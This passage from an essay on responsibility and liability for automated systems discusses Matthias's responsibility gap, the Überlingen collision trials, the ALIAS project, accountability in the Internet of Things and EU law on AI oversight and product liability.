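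The second premise is true of fewer machines than Matthias suggested. One of his examples is a program for diagnosing lung cancer, which its designers had set to raise false alarms rather than miss a tumour. Matthias thought the programmer could not justly be held responsible for a false alarm, but the designers had a good deal of control because they knew there would be false alarms and chose to accept them. The premise is more convincing for machines that learn after delivery. Porter and colleagues explain that each copy may then behave differently, so engineers learn little about the others by testing one, and they may be unable to tell a design error from a learning error.

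To support the third premise, Matthias listed traffic control among the tasks that simple, verifiable programs cannot handle. But society can also use learned models that no longer change, as EASA has chosen for aviation.

The most important reply is that people who deploy a machine they cannot predict are responsible for that decision. Matthias imagined a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. Even if the maker did not foresee the galloping, it could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might hurt somebody, and it could have limited the robot's speed. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there might have been no safer alternative. The point is different, but blame for an accident often depends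 on whether the manufacturer should have sold the machine as it did.

This reply does not fully close the gap. If the maker tested the robot well, limited its speed and warned the parents, and the child still got hurt, there may be nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and Matthias notes that taxes and insurance spread the cost. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look worse than it is, because civil law can make a company pay for an injury without finding it at fault.

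Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. That makes it a problem of corporate power as well as of predicting what systems will do.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that operators would be blamed for failures over which they had limited control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft.

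After some accidents, only the human operator has been convicted. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to reliable automation. After two airliners collided over Zagreb in 1976, killing 176 people, a court convicted only the upper-sector controller, who had been working without an assistant, and imposed a seven-year prison sentence.

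### The Überlingen trials

The proceedings over the 2002 Überlingen collision are a better test because several courts considered the same accident and reached very different conclusions about who should answer for it.

| Court | Who had to answer | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, 2006 (civil) | The German state | It had never validly transferred control of the airspace |
| Bülach, 2007 (criminal) | Three Skyguide managers and a maintenance project leader | They failed to deal with known risks |
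| Barcelona, 2010 (civil) | Two makers of TCAS | Unclear instructions to pilots |
| Barcelona, 2012 (appeal) | The same makers, as solely responsible | Faults in TCAS and its instructions |
| Madrid, 2015 (final appeal) | The same makers, jointly with Skyguide's control centre | A manufacturing fault and unclear instructions |

The controller on duty never stood trial. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed the controller to death.

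In 2006 Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), they were three managers, the project leader for the maintenance work, a technician, a technical system manager, a supervisor and the second controller, who had been on a break. The court in Bülach gave the managers suspended one-year prison sentences and the project leader a suspended fine of 13,500 francs. It acquitted the other four, partly because it was common practice at the time to leave one controller in charge when traffic was light.

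That practice was also the main reason the court convicted the managers. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that the court blamed them for tolerating it, although it was incompatible with safety rules and they knew the repairs would make the controller's work harder. This is consistent with finding the other employees not guilty, since they followed an accepted practice that the managers could have changed. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the managers blamed the controllers, and that the judge rejected any defendant's excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster.

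The managers tried to shift the blame onto the controllers, but the court did not let them. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two EUROCONTROL staff, describes the verdict as part of a shift of criminal blame from the people closest to an accident towards management. One verdict is limited evidence for this, since prosecutors never had to decide whether to charge the controller who had given the late instruction. They did not charge the head of Skyguide, who had no "direct responsibility" and had not been aware of the conditions. If senior managers can avoid charges because they were unaware of the conditions, they have less reason to find out how their night shifts work.

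Later Swiss cases had mixed outcomes. 1815.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Verurteilung eines Fluglotsen* reports that Switzerland's highest court upheld a controller's conviction for the first time, in a case about aircraft that came too close in 2013. Skyguide announced that a Zurich court had overturned a ruling against a controller over a 2012 near miss in which nobody was hurt. Controllers can therefore still face trial when there is no accident.

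### When the state or the maker has to answer

Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued Germany because the collision happened in German airspace. Germany could not pass the claim on to Skyguide. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) quotes the Konstanz court as saying that Germany had never effectively transferred the "sovereign task" of securing its airspace. Germany was therefore still legally liable for airspace it no longer controlled in practice. The airline and Germany settled in 2013 before the case had resolved the legal issues, according to Travel Radar, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

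Skyguide settled with victims' families in 2003 and 2004. The company was not a defendant in Bülach, though the verdict against its managers was largely about how it staffed the centre. After the verdict, Skyguide attributed the accident mainly to "systemic causes". That description is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company because it doesn't specify who has to change anything.

The families of 30 of the dead also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS equipment. An American court sent the case to Spain, where the Tupolev had been heading. The first Spanish court put 60% of the responsibility on the company running the control centre, 20% on the pilot and 20% on the makers. It held the makers partly responsible because their pilot's guide did not make clear that crews should follow TCAS over a controller. The appeal court then held the makers solely responsible.

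Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, took a middle position in *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015). It kept the findings that the instructions were unclear and that TCAS should have reversed its commands but did not. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the BFU's account, in which the installed version could not have reversed them. But the court excused the makers for not installing better reversal logic, because they had to build what the FAA had approved. The FAA approved an improved version only in April 2009, almost seven years after the collision.

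The court also thought Skyguide's failings were about as serious as the makers'. For every million dollars of compensation, Honeywell had to pay $500,000, because New Jersey law did not let it share blame with a company that was not a defendant. Arizona law did allow this, so the court cut ACSS's half to $250,000. The families would have to get anything more from Skyguide.

Nobody in the case had to answer for the approved design, because the makers could not change it and the regulator was not a defendant. This is also a responsibility gap, but TCAS does not learn, and the gap arose from rules about who may change a design.

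### Settling liability before the accident

The European project ALIAS (Addressing Liability in Automated Systems) proposed dealing with such questions while engineers are still designing a system. *Liability and automation* describes the project's main proposed tool, a "Legal Case" that would accompany the safety and human-factors assessments air traffic projects already prepare. The developers would identify each task, who or what performs it and how well it should be done. They would then consider the kinds of error that might occur, from honest mistakes to recklessness, and choose a suitable sanction or incentive for each.

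The project treated liability as a way to prevent accidents as well as to pay for them. One of its planned questions was whether a company should be liable for dividing tasks badly between people and machines. At Zurich, for example, a court could ask whether someone should have arranged for the controller to be notified automatically of what TCAS had ordered.

ALIAS also considered whether software makers should be liable without fault. Supporters say makers can best prevent defects and spread the cost. Opponents reply that the risk is hard to insure and might drive out small firms and free software. American courts had already treated faulty aeronautical charts, unlike books, as defective products, and the project noted that one could argue the same for software. The Legal Case resembles the procedure Boos and Grote tried in two pharmacies and has the same weakness, since a careful list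 of duties does not guarantee that anyone has the power to carry them out.

### Finding the responsible company

In a connected home, several companies may be responsible for an outcome, and the householder may not know who they are. *Accountability in the Internet of Things*, a 2018 article by Jatinder Singh and colleagues, attributes this difficulty partly to such devices forming "systems of systems". Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, describe how this happens. One company's sensor sends data to a second company's cloud service, which classifies the data with a third company's model and sends a command to a fourth company's heater. Each developer understands only part of the chain. A faulty reading at the start can cause trouble much later in a device that works perfectly.

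Norval and colleagues want every company in the chain to record, for others to review, which systems exchanged data, what each did with it and why the company chose that design. Publishing all the code would be less useful, because most people could not read it and it would not show who had supplied what. A record that the thermostat acted on a tariff from the electricity company would at least show the householder with the cold living room whom to call.

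This is a more ordinary problem than the one Matthias describes. Someone may well have made a careless decision, but nobody can trace it. Better records would help with that, but they would do little about harm that no company could have foreseen.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

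Air traffic control falls largely outside these direct duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic and electricity supply, but not air traffic. For aviation, the Act requires the European Commission to take the design requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. A controller's means of overriding software will therefore depend mainly on rules EASA is still drafting. An ordinary learning thermostat would probably not count as high-risk either.

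The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The revised Product Liability Directive will take effect sooner, since member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, which settles for the EU the question ALIAS had raised. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. The maker remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

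This weakens the manufacturer's defence in Matthias's examples. If the robot dog's learned gallop made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the injured child could get compensation even though nobody had predicted the gallop. The directive also helps victims deal with complex supply chains. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

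It has large gaps, though. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so neither the executive who missed the meeting nor a passenger stranded by a failure like the one at NATS in 2023 would get anything under it. Makers still have a defence, similar to the one that excused the TCAS design, if the defect resulted from following legal requirements. National law still governs claims against an air traffic service for poor staffing. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

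### Would moving liability make systems easier to control?

The directive and the Bülach verdict partly match Grote's proposal that accountability should follow control. It is less certain whether this improves design. In 1994 the United States barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents then became less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. For example, they made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans.

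This is evidence that more liability for makers does not always mean more safety. It is weaker evidence against Grote, because controllers cannot refuse to use the software they are given, whereas a private pilot can decide not to fly an old plane at night. Liability for makers is most useful where users can take few precautions themselves.

A more serious worry is that makers would protect themselves by restricting operators. A company liable for every bad outcome might lock the settings, or tell controllers always to accept the software's advice so that it could blame them if they deviated. A strict rule is right for TCAS, because each crew has to rely on the other to obey. It would be a bad rule for advice about a conflict ten minutes away, when the controller may have information the software lacks. Air traffic managers who fear prosecution may also restrict their controllers, which is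 the risk of central supervision that Weyer warned about.

European aviation law contains part of a remedy in the principle of "just culture". Under it, staff should not be punished for honest decisions that fit their training and experience, but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This encourages people to report mistakes, which is the only way an organisation learns about most near misses. But the principle gives staff limited protection in criminal courts, as the Swiss controllers found.

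The other part would be to hold makers liable for taking control away from operators as well as for giving bad advice. After an accident, a court could ask whether the operator would probably have prevented it with better information or a working override. A maker that had removed the override to protect itself would then have weakened its own legal position.
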